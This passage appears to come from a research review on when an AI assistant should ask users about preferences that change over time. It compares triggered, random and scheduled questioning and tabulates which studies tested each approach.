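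The uncertainty version has the blind spot described earlier. If it estimates a 10% chance that the user is busy at four o'clock, and a new job then fills that hour with calls, it won't ask. The random version would eventually ask at that hour.

This study tested several rules for timing with real people and real interruptions, but three features of its design limit what it shows about triggers. The groups received very different numbers of questions, so any difference between their models could reflect the number of labels as well as their timing. The last two versions share a rule for asking and differ mainly in how they treat old labels, so comparing them tests the update more than the trigger. And whether someone is busy may change many times a day, while a preference for short replies may last for years.

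### Which comparisons researchers have run

A full test of divergence-triggered questions would compare them with no questions, random questions and scheduled questions. It would use the fair conditions set out at the beginning and include users whose preferences change at known times. Each study below covers part of this test.

| Study | Do users change? | What it compares | What it leaves out |
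|---|---|---|---|
| *HorizonBench* | Yes, simulated | Histories with and without a statement of the change | Any decision to ask |
| Shen and colleagues | They change topic; changes of preference unknown | All labels with a fifth of them | Control over which labels arrive |
| Basu and colleagues | Yes, simulated moods | Chosen with random questions, in equal numbers | Timing, since the system asks every round |
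| Kapoor and Horvitz, 2007 | Unknown, two people's recorded work | Value-based with uncertainty-based asking | Preferences; testing on later data |
| Kapoor and Horvitz, 2008 | Probably, during two weeks of work | Random, uncertainty-based and value-based asking | Preferences; a timetable; equal numbers |
| Monitored Dueling Bandits | Yes, simulated | Learning with and without a change detector | Timing, since every round yields a label |
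| Active Preference Acquisition | No | No questions, random questions and two value-based rules | Change |

None of these studies compares all four policies at equal numbers of labels with users whose preferences change. None compares the two policies that matter most for the argument, a trigger and a timetable that ask the same number of questions, so there is no experiment to check the earlier calculation comparing them against.

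The *HorizonBench* generator could support such an experiment. It records each simulated user's preferences for every day of the six months, so the user could answer a question truthfully at any point. A researcher could allow each policy 26 questions per user, an average of one a week, and score the assistant's replies after each change. The result would still favour triggers somewhat, because every change in these histories follows a life event that the user mentions. A fair comparison with a timetable would also need changes that the user gives no sign of.
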